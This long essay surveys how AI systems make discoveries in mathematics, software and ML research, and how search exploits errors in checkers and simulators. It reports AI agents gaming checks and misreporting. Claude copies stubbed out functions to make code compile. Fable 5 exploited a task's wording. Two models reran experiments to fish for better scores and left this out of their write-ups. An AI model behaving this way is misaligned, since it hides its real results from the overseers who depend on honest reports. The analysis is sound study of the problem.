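Unlike AlphaZero, which started from the rules alone, none of the mathematical systems started with only the axioms.

AlphaProof comes closest to pure self-play. Its reward came from checking proofs in Lean, it learned from proofs it had found itself, and in Test-Time RL it generated its own tasks, a form of self-play. But its policy was a language model already trained on human text, and its main supply of problems came from a million written by people, which reflect a good deal of human judgement about what is interesting and within reach. AlphaProof is therefore a success of reinforcement learning with an exact checker, but only in part a success of self-play.

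The systems of 2026 are further from AlphaZero. Claude and OpenAI's models are general language models, which learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including much of published mathematics, before they practice on problems. Developers then train them by reinforcement on tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI's announcement of the 722 manuscripts gives computing costs and summaries of the model's reasoning but does not describe its training, so outsiders can't tell how much each stage contributed. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods to work for "anything you can definitely test". Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, raises the possibility that the ability does not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding.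 Both could be right, since definite tests are easiest to find in mathematics and coding.

The amount of human guidance varied. Alpöge had studied the tools of number theory for years with this problem in mind. By his account, which Mowshowitz reproduces, he thought of combining two approaches that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the real problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The argument is based on one by Sergei Stepanov for a related problem. Alpöge's timeline begins with a result from OpenAI's October release. In September, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster had also made progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow, hours before OpenAI announced its own solution. They were following a programme begun by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Computational Complexity's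 *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

OpenAI's October results probably needed less human guidance, since few people could have closely directed work on 4,000 problems. But the problems and the definitions used to state them came from the existing literature. The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis builds directly on Mathlib, which people wrote over about nine years.

These results are strong evidence that a system with broad knowledge of mathematics and an exact checker can make major discoveries. A system may also be able to make them from the axioms alone, but these results are not evidence of that, and nobody has shown it.

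### Statements that miss their meaning

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement. It cannot check that the statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. In slightly different notation, it reads:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : ℕ, 2 < k → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k
```

The second line means that for all natural numbers x, y, z and k, if k is greater than 2, then xᵏ + yᵏ does not equal zᵏ. Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns only positive integers.

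People soon notice a mistake like this, because no proof will compile. Errors that make a statement too easy to prove are more dangerous. In Lean, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. If someone uses natural numbers to state that a firm's revenue minus its costs is never negative, the statement is true of every firm, and a prover will prove it at once. Software tests have the same weakness, since a program can pass them all without doing what its users want.

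In OpenAI's collection of formalised results, about 38 of the 290 theorems that come with Lean code have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. Paper 194, for example, claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise and, according to Xena, it seems to have published before some of the formal versions were complete. But a reader who saw the paper beside working Lean code could easily conclude that Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

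An expert can usually spot such a mismatch by reading the statement, but this becomes difficult when the statement relies on definitions that Mathlib lacks. A proposed entry for DeepMind's Formal Conjectures, a library of open problems stated in Lean, needs over 10,000 lines of new code just to state the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

The company Axiom has gone further and produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, including the 26 exceptional ones known as sporadic groups. The meaning of Axiom's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, and considers the proof's existence the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good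 evidence against some errors, such as a group missing from the list, which would make the statement false and therefore unprovable. But a definition that was too broad might change what the statement means and still leave it provable.

Nobody could have adjusted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis to suit the proof. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes how people added the zeta function and the statement to Mathlib, more than a year before the proof existed. Mathlib also uses the same definition of ζ to prove facts that mathematicians already knew.

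Even when a formal statement is correct, its proof establishes only that statement. For example, Lean can confirm that a stated physical theory implies a certain result, but not that the theory describes nature.

### Which theorems are worth having

The rules of chess define the aim as well as the moves. The rules of logic determine what follows from the axioms but give no reason to prefer one consequence to another. A program could print theorems forever, starting with 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + 2 = 3, and the kernel would accept every one.

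The kernel also accepts any valid proof, however it works. Five days after Alpöge's release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite his 17 million lines as about 76,000. Rubinstein reports that all six kernels he ran accepted the short version. A proof less than a hundredth as long is far better for anyone who wants to understand the argument, but the kernel gives the same result for both.

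Understanding has come more slowly than verification. Rubinstein used several AI models to draft a 265-page explanation of the proof for the zeta function. The November 22 version does not fully prove 13 intermediate claims on which the hypothesis rests, although the Lean proof is complete. Mathematicians had hoped that a proof would bring new ideas for other problems, but Williams wrote on November 24 that this one was too long and rough to tell whether it does. In its October 26 announcement, OpenAI called its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" that outside experts would have to turn into understanding.

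Definitions also call for judgement. A definition is neither true nor false, so the kernel can check only that it is well formed. A clumsy definition can lengthen every later proof that uses it, and it becomes harder to replace as more work depends on it. This may be partly why *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), which supports a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics, warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Tau Ceti, the AI-written library that contains Axiom's statement, divides the work accordingly. Lean's website explains that people direct the library through roadmaps of what to formalise, AI systems write and review the code, and the kernel checks the proofs.

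## Software that can be run and tested

Few programs come with a formal proof, but anyone can run one and see what it does. The computer that runs a program in training does the same thing as the computer that runs it later, so there is no simulator error in the output. Whether the program is any good is a separate matter, and four questions help to decide it:

- What output does it give?
- Is that output correct for every input?
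- How fast is it on real hardware?
- Does it do what its users need?

Running the program settles only the first of these in full. Here is a function that should determine whether a year is a leap year:

```
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

Suppose a leap-year function returns True if the year divides evenly by 4. This is right for every year from 1901 to 2099, so a programmer who tests it on recent years will find nothing wrong. But it is wrong for 1900 and 2100, which are not leap years. A proof of correctness would have to cover every year, and someone would first have to state the full rule formally. As in mathematics, that formal statement could be wrong. The function's speed depends on the chip, so it has to be measured. Even a function that is correct for the Gregorian calendar is useless to an office that uses the Islamic calendar.

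### Multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications

A matrix is a grid of numbers, and neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices. The ordinary method takes eight multiplications for two 2×2 matrices. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. For example, one entry of the answer should be a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂. Strassen's method computes two products,

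m₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂) and m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂,

and adds them. When one multiplies out the brackets, the a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel and the right entry remains. Both products also help with other entries, which is where the saving comes from. This piece of algebra is a proof that covers every possible input, and a computer can check it in an instant.

The entries may be blocks of a larger matrix, so the same method can be used to multiply the blocks. Applying it twice multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of the ordinary method's 64.

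In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor turned the search for such methods into a game for one player, and learned it with a version of AlphaZero's method. The starting position is a three-dimensional table of numbers, T, that records which products belong in which entry of the answer. Each move picks one multiplication, such as m₃, and subtracts its contribution from the table. The player loses a point per move and finishes when only zeros remain. The moves then add up to the original table:

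T = u₁⊗v₁⊗w₁ + … + u_R⊗v_R⊗w_R

In each term, u and v give the two sums to multiply, and w gives the entries that use the result. R is the number of multiplications. A finished game therefore gives a correct method, regardless of which policy played it.

AlphaTensor found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices with 47 multiplications in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Vandergrift and colleagues cite AlphaTensor as having answered whether two rounds of Strassen's method were optimal. It showed that they were not, but only in that arithmetic. In a separate experiment, DeepMind rewarded AlphaTensor for speed on two chips and reported methods 10–20% faster than the usual ones. Those speeds were measured on the two chips, so the result may not hold for others.

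DeepMind's later system, AlphaEvolve, improves programs instead of playing the game itself. A language model proposes changes to a program, an evaluator runs and scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. For matrix multiplication, the programs searched for good multiplication methods. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve matched the best known result for 38 of 54 matrix sizes and improved on it for 14. Its most famous discovery is a method that multiplies 4×4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. Applied recursively to blocks, this method takes about N^2.792 steps for N×N matrices, compared with N^2.807 for Strassen's method.

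AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4×4 matrices was of limited value because it used complex numbers, and multiplying two of those takes at least three ordinary multiplications. In June 2025, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed the need for them. The same paper also took AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying a 3×4 matrix by a 4×7 one, which used complex numbers too, and algebraically transformed it into one that uses ordinary fractions.

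An algorithm can use fewer multiplications and still take more work. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) gives a version of 4×4 matrix multiplication with 48 multiplications and 204 other operations, mostly additions. Two rounds of a well-known variant of Strassen's method take 49 multiplications and 165 additions, so the new version saves one multiplication but adds 39 other operations. That is a poor trade when the matrix entries are single numbers. It looks excellent when they are blocks of 1,000×1,000 numbers, since an ordinary block multiplication takes about two billion operations and 39 block additions take 39 million. But these counts leave out the work of fetching the numbers from memory, so someone still has to time the new version.

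In August 2026, AlphaEvolve also helped with a more theoretical question, the value of ω, the smallest exponent for which N×N matrices can be multiplied in about N^ω steps. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve repeatedly rewrote an optimisation program, which ran for about five hours on one chip and returned an upper bound on ω. The program used rounded decimals, so a rounding error could have made the bound look better than it was. To rule this out, the researchers converted the final solution to exact fractions and recomputed everything from those, replacing each logarithm with a fraction that could only make the bound worse.

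### Sorting a few numbers faster

DeepMind's AlphaDev, announced in 2023, applied AlphaZero's method to sorting. Large sorting programs repeatedly call small routines that sort three, four or five items, so small savings in those routines add up. AlphaDev built such routines one machine instruction at a time, and its reward depended on whether the routine sorted test lists correctly and how fast it ran. It found a routine for three items that was one instruction shorter than the one in use.

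Testing usually covers only some of a program's inputs, but it can show that a short sorting routine is correct for all of them. A routine that only compares and moves items depends on their order and not their values, so if it handles every possible order correctly, it is correct for all numbers. Three items have 13 possible orders, counting ties, and five have 541. DeepMind reported speed gains from its sorting routines of up to 70% for short lists and about 1.7% for lists of more than 250,000 items, and the routines were added to a standard C++ library.

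| Result | What establishes correctness | What establishes speed |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor's 47 multiplications | Algebra, for all inputs | Nothing; DeepMind timed other methods |
| AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications | Algebra, for all inputs | Operation counts in part, then a stopwatch |
| The new bound on ω | Exact fractions | Nothing; it concerns growth, not seconds |
| AlphaDev's sorting routines | Tests of every order | A stopwatch |

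### Systems that set their own programming tasks

People chose the problems in all these cases. Self-play on code goes further, because the system also chooses what to practise. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one language model both proposes tasks and solves them. There are three kinds of task, which the leap-year function can illustrate:

- Given the function and the input 2024, predict the output.
- Given the function and the output False, find an input that produces it.
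- Given several inputs and their outputs, write the function.

The computer first runs each proposed program. This shows that the program works and, as *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains, supplies a correct answer to compare with the solver's. The solver earns a reward for a right answer. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's average success rate, or nothing if the solver always fails. A task that the solver gets right a quarter of the time therefore earns the proposer 0.75, and one that it always gets right earns nothing. This helps with a problem that theorem provers also face, which is finding tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard.

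The trained model did better on coding and mathematics than comparable models that had practised on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. It had practised only on code, so its gain in mathematics transferred from coding. The "zero" in the title refers only to the practice problems, since the model, like AlphaProof, had already learned from human text.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) applies the idea to real software projects. A model inserts a bug into working code and supplies tests that fail because of it. The same model then tries to repair the code and earns a reward if the tests pass. When simply told to insert bugs, the model soon produced little more than superficial one-line changes, so the researchers had to design the instructions carefully. They also turned failed repairs into new bugs, which were harder because they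 combined two mistakes.

The researchers compared self-play with ordinary reinforcement learning on problem descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. Self-play gave better results throughout training and raised the model's scores by 10.4 and 7.8 points on two benchmarks of real programming problems. It also beat training on a fixed set of bugs from earlier rounds, which suggests that it helped to keep inventing new bugs as the solver improved.

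A Go program that plays against itself is practising the same task it is meant to perform. With software, no rule ensures that practice on bugs a model invents carries over to bugs that people report, so the evidence for this has to come from the benchmark gains. Those gains are evidence only to the extent that code that passes a benchmark's tests is good code.

### Would anyone accept the code?

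SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 problems from real open-source projects. An AI system writes a patch (a change to the code), which counts as a solution if it passes automated tests. The research organisation METR wanted to know how often the people who maintain such projects would accept, or "merge", a patch that passes.

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 problems. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches that people had written and the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by the 68% figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%.

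After this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than when judged by the automated tests. Some patches were verbose or ignored a project's conventions, which the tests did not check. Others broke other code or failed to solve the original problem, so passing the tests did not guarantee that a patch worked.

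An earlier METR study of one model on 18 tasks found no patch ready to merge as it stood. Its tasks were much larger, with human solutions averaging over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. METR's own staff reviewed the patches.

METR warns against reading the newer result as a limit on what AI can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise a patch after review. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025, and later models may do better. Scores seemed to be rising 9.6 points a year more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the tests, but this difference was no longer significant when METR counted only the best model at each time.

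Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that programmers often write tests to check a particular change, so the tests may reject a different solution that works equally well. This seems to have been rare in METR's sample. The maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one of them.

### When the old program is the checker

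Nobody has written down everything users will want from a new feature. A rewrite largely avoids this problem because the old program already shows what the new one should do. This made some very large projects possible in 2026.

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code. Its creator had written it in Zig, where programmers have to release memory by hand, and it had crashes and memory leaks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many mistakes in handling memory. Sumner works for Anthropic, which had bought Bun.

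Sumner first spent three hours with Claude on a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, then tried it on three of the 1,448 files. About 64 copies of Claude then worked in parallel. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation and two others, which could not see its reasoning, looked for mistakes. The first complete translation had about 16,000 compiler errors. When told to make the code compile, some copies replaced the faulty functions with empty ones, so he had to change the instructions.

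Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. On one platform they made about 1.39 million checks. The new version cost around $165,000 and passed all the tests on six platforms 11 days after work began. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

The tests still missed some regressions, meaning things that worked before the rewrite but not after it. Sumner counts 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one case, Claude translated a Zig check into a Rust check that looked almost the same and contained a step that updated a list of files. Rust removes such checks from the released version, so the feature worked while programmers were testing it but broke for users. In another, a temporary value left in the code cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million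 to 270,272. Real projects exceeded that limit, though the tests had not.

However, the new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one and runs 2–5% faster on Sumner's benchmarks. In a test that built the same project 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, switched to the new Bun in June, and Sumner writes that hardly anyone noticed. Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code and found a version of Bun that was not yet available as a regular release.

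Decompilation, which recovers readable source code from a finished program whose source is unavailable, such as an old video game, allows an even stricter check. In "matching" decompilation, according to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026), the new source has to compile to the same bytes as the original. A test suite only samples a program's behaviour, but a program with identical bytes does the same thing on every input. An AI agent can check its work this way for hours without a person. TechSpot adds that many of the games completed in 2026 also drew on five or six years of work by volunteers.

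*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) shows what happened without such a check. Heumann set four AI agents to decompile a first-person shooter, three to write code and one to review it. After a month they had covered about 80% of the game, and their version started, displayed its menu and loaded maps. The code was easy to read, but much of it was wrong. The agents had invented some logic, left out other parts, and replaced simple memory lookups with far slower ones. The reviewing agent could compare the code with the original, but it often accepted the explanations in the other agents' comments.

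Part of the problem was that Heumann had also asked for improvements, such as bug fixes and versions for other systems, so a difference from the original was not necessarily a mistake. He postponed the improvements and added an automatic check that each function behaved like the original. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens to rebuild* identifies the game as *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* and reports that 83% of its functions now match byte for byte. An exact copy is easy to verify because any difference from the original counts as an error, even an improvement such as a bug fix.

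### Machine learning research

Machine learning research also takes place entirely in software, so a researcher can run the system being studied rather than a model of it. But nobody can tell from a new training method's code whether it will produce a better model. The researcher has to train a model and measure its performance, which can take thousands of hours of chip time, and the result varies from run to run because training involves chance.

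AI systems have made progress where the target is a clear number. In one competition, entrants train a small language model, NanoGPT, to a fixed standard as fast as possible. METR (2026) examined four records from late 2025 and early 2026 that AI systems shared with people. All were real improvements, such as better use of a chip's memory, but METR judged none to be a deep idea. It added that four records are too few to show that AI produces fewer deep ideas than people do. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* covers a similar contest, in which entrants train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible on one chip. Claude Fable 5 did best, though partly by exploiting the wording of the task.

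In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI set a more open task, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The task tested whether a model could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that it had never seen. That method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 hours of chip time each, with no internet access.

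Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and with equal training time the part that counted achieved only 15%. It appeared to rely on techniques already available to Sol. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models reported more than they had achieved. They reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up barely mentioned the reruns, and Sol's did not mention them at all. People had to go through the records to find out which gains were real, whereas a proof checker would have rejected a false proof at once.

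The models faced other obstacles besides lacking a good idea. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably learned about SDPO in training, but neither fully matched it. Astra scored highest with a partial version of the method, while Fable 5.1 began to build it but gave up after several poor results. These results cover only one human method, so models might do better or worse on others.

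AI can speed up research a good deal even when it can't do all of it alone. A METR investigation at Anthropic, published in November 2026, estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times and says AI's own contribution to the research probably caused most of the increase. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but not on that investigation, concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Researchers working with the models at Anthropic can choose the questions and discard bad results, while Epoch's test left both jobs to the model.

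## How search turns a simulator's errors into false discoveries

In Epoch's test of AI research, two models reran almost identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Something similar happens when a search runs in an imperfect simulator, even if nobody intends it. The search tries many candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. That candidate may be good, or an error in the simulator may have raised its score. Trying more candidates gives the search more chances to find such an error. The harm depends on how large the errors usually are and how often very large ones occur.

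### How small errors add up over many steps

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in 2002, limits how much a policy's value in a simulator can differ from its value in the world. A policy's value is its expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37% as much as a reward now. If every reward is between 0 and 1, the policy's value is between 0 and 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

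Suppose the simulator gets every reward right but is slightly wrong about what happens next. After the policy acts in state s, let p(s′) be the real probability that s′ follows and p̂(s′) the simulator's probability. The sum of the absolute differences between them is at most ε in every state. If V is the policy's value in the world and V̂ its value in the simulator, then

V(s) = r(s) + γ Σ p(s′)V(s′) and V̂(s) = r(s) + γ Σ p̂(s′)V̂(s′).

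Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the standard proof, which takes four steps:

1. Subtract one equation from the other. The rewards cancel, which leaves V(s) − V̂(s) = γ Σ (p − p̂)V + γ Σ p̂(V − V̂).
2. The sum Σ (p − p̂)V is the effect of a single wrong step. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so subtracting the same constant from every value leaves this sum unchanged. If the constant is the midpoint of the possible values, 1/(2(1 − γ)), no value is further than that from zero, and the sum is at most ε/(2(1 − γ)).
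3. Let D be the largest gap between V and V̂ in any state. The sum Σ p̂(V − V̂) is an average of such gaps, so it is at most D.
4. Therefore D ≤ γε/(2(1 − γ)) + γD. Solving for D gives D ≤ γε/(2(1 − γ)²).

The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because an error can occur at any step, and each error can affect all later rewards. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 49.5 on a scale of 100, although the simulator misplaces only half a percent of the probability at each step.

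The standard proof overcounts because it lets probability that has already diverged from the simulator diverge again. Lobel and Parr show that the exact worst-case error is 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2)), or 33.1 in this example. The error is this large for a pump that earns 1 per step while it runs. In the simulator, the pump runs forever and earns 100. In reality, it breaks permanently with a probability of 0.005 at each step, so it earns only 66.9.

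Most real gaps are much smaller. Errors affect a policy only in the states it visits, and *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that averages the error over those states. Confusing two states also does little harm if they are about equally good, whereas the simulator in the pump example confuses the best state with the worst. A shorter horizon also limits the gap. With γ = 0.9, the same ε allows a gap of at most 0.45 on a scale of 10. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports only small differences between predicted and actual rewards on a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum, and suggests that the program avoided larger ones by predicting only a short way ahead and replanning at every step.

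But training changes which states a policy visits. If the simulator wrongly gives high rewards in some unusual situation, a policy trained in the simulator will learn to reach that situation. Lobel and Parr also show that the best policy in the simulator can fall short of the truly best policy by up to twice the gap, since the simulator may overestimate the value of the first and underestimate the value of the second.

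### Why the winner looks better than it is

*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that when people choose the option with the highest estimated value, it tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if the estimates are right on average. Suppose three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will average 0.85, so the chosen option will fall short of its estimate by 0.85 on average.

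Real differences between the options reduce the disappointment, which averages 0.54 if the true values are one unit apart and 0.07 if they are three units apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) published these figures in a correction after a reader found an error in their simulation. The original paper had given 0.22 for options one unit apart.

In a simulator, each candidate's score is its true quality plus an error. Suppose quality and error are independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because they have the same spread, the winner's score is on average half quality and half error.

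| Candidates tried | Winner's average score | Winner's true quality | What a perfect simulator would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

More search still helps here, because the winner among a million candidates is almost twice as good as the winner among a hundred. But the amount by which its score overstates its quality also nearly doubles. If the errors had twice the spread of true quality, they would make up four fifths of the winner's score.

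Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a Bayesian prior expectation of what values are plausible. Here, that means halving every score, which corrects the forecast but doesn't change the ranking. The ranking can change when the simulator is more reliable for some candidates than for others. A candidate that scores 6 with an error standard deviation of 1 has an expected quality of 3, while one that scores 5 with an error standard deviation of only 0.5 has an expected quality of 4 and is the better choice.

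### When a few errors are enormous

Normal distributions make very large errors extremely rare. Suppose the simulator also has a bug that one candidate in 10,000 triggers, and the bug adds a random amount between 0 and 1,000 to the score. A search of 100 candidates will usually miss the bug, and the winner's true quality will average about 1.8, as before. A search of a million will include about 100 candidates that trigger it, and one of those with the largest bonuses will win. Its true quality will average about 0.1, hardly better than a candidate picked at random, so the larger search loses nearly all the gain that the smaller one made.

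Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result of this kind. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Let Q be true quality and E an error independent of it. If E has a sufficiently heavier tail than Q, then the expected quality of the candidates that score above a threshold t falls back to the overall average as t rises:

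E[Q | Q + E ≥ t] → E[Q].

If the errors are light-tailed, as normally distributed errors are, and quality has no upper limit, expected quality keeps rising instead. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that power-law errors can even make the measure and the goal negatively correlated, so that raising the measure does harm.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two programs that score language models' answers. The scores appeared to be light-tailed, most clearly on 16,000 texts written by a language model. That is reassuring about those programs, but the researchers warn that error and quality are probably not independent in practice. The same concern applies to simulators of physical systems. Candidates with extreme scores are often unlike anything the modeller checked, and the simulator's errors are likely to be largest for them.

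### An agent that did well in the wrong game

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent inside a learned simulator of a scene from the video game Doom, then ran it in the actual game. The agent has to avoid fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

The researchers recorded 10,000 games in which the agent moved at random. One neural network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers. Another learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die, and this second network then replaced the game. A search algorithm adjusted the 1,088 parameters of a small policy so that the agent would survive as long as possible in the simulated game.

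In early runs, the agent found ways to move that kept the monsters from firing or made fireballs disappear as they formed. Neither trick is possible in Doom. They were easier to find because the policy could read the predicting network's internal state, much as if a player could read the game's memory.

The simulator picks each new frame at random from a range of predictions, and a setting called temperature controls how much randomness it uses. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures:

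| Temperature | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random policy | – | 210 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the agents scored almost perfectly in the simulator and slightly worse than a random policy in the game. Choosing the temperature with the highest simulator score would have meant choosing the one that did worst in the game out of the five. This happened partly because the agents exploited errors in the simulator, and partly because the simulator gave them too little to learn from. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did.

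Raising the temperature added randomness, which made the simulator harder to exploit. At a temperature of 1.15, the agent did better in the game than in the simulator and beat the top score of 820 on a public leaderboard. At 1.30, the simulator was so difficult that the agent learned less. The simulator scores alone could not have shown which temperature was best. Ha and Schmidhuber found out by running each agent in the actual game 100 times, which is much easier to do with a video game than with a robot or a drug.

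### Bugs in hand-written physics

Programmers who write a physics simulator by hand also make mistakes, and a search can find them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects 32 anecdotes about evolutionary search, which repeatedly copies and alters the best candidates. Several of them involve faulty physics:

- In the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that swam. His simulator advanced time in small jumps, and its errors built up when motion was fast. Some creatures twitched small body parts rapidly and shot through the water on energy that came from the errors.
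- Sims's jumping creatures knocked two corners of their own bodies together, which triggered a bug that threw them into the air.
- A simulator of soft robots used longer time steps for bodies with few cells. Tiny robots evolved that sank into the ground between steps. The simulator pushed them back out, and they vibrated their way forward.
- A program for braking aircraft on a carrier learned to apply a force too large for the computer to store. The number rolled over to zero, so the program got a perfect score for a gentle landing.
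- A search for low-energy arrangements of carbon put every atom at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next search broke another physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

The simulators had worked well enough on ordinary cases. Sims's method, for example, was accurate for typical motion, but the search moved towards motion that the method simulated inaccurately.

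A poorly chosen measure of success can produce results just as odd in a simulator that has the physics right. When Sims rewarded creatures for their average speed over ten seconds, they evolved into tall towers that fell over. A real tower would fall over too, so the fault lay in the measure, and a better simulator would not have fixed it.

Self-play also finds bugs. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells an experiment in which two teams learned hide-and-seek in a simulated room with movable boxes and ramps. The seekers learned to jump onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter, which worked because the program let them push themselves along without touching the ground. The hiders learned to press a ramp into a corner at the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and the seekers could not use it. These are real discoveries as strategies for the game, because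 the program's rules allow them and they win, but they are false as claims about physical boxes and ramps.

Working with real hardware removes simulator error, but search can still exploit the checker. Dharna and colleagues also describe a 2002 experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used evolutionary search to build an electronic circuit that would produce a steady wave. The winning circuit had a nearly perfect score but produced no steady wave of its own. It had become a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers, and these signals looked stable during the two milliseconds when the checker measured them.

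### Learned simulators for robots

Engineers now train some robots in neural-network simulators learned from video, because contact between a hand and a soft object is hard to describe in equations. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, warns that such simulators can be "pathologically incorrect" outside their training data. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) adds that a fixed simulator fails most often in the states a changed policy visits. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that tighter analysis of the simulation lemma can offer little more, so progress has to come from how engineers train simulators.

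One approach is to use the exploits to find the simulator's errors. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) taught a humanoid robot to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. They first trained a simulator on 16.5 hours of recordings from the real robot. In that simulator, a policy learned to move the hand into a lifting pose, and the box then teleported into its grasp. In another case, the hand pulled the box towards itself without touching it.

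The researchers then ran these policies on the real robot and trained the simulator on recordings of the results. Seven rounds of this added 4.4 hours of data. The final policy, which had practised only in the simulator, lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts. A policy that imitated human demonstrations succeeded in 7, but ten attempts are too few to show which policy is better. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, which had learned more slowly in the same simulator, succeeded only once.

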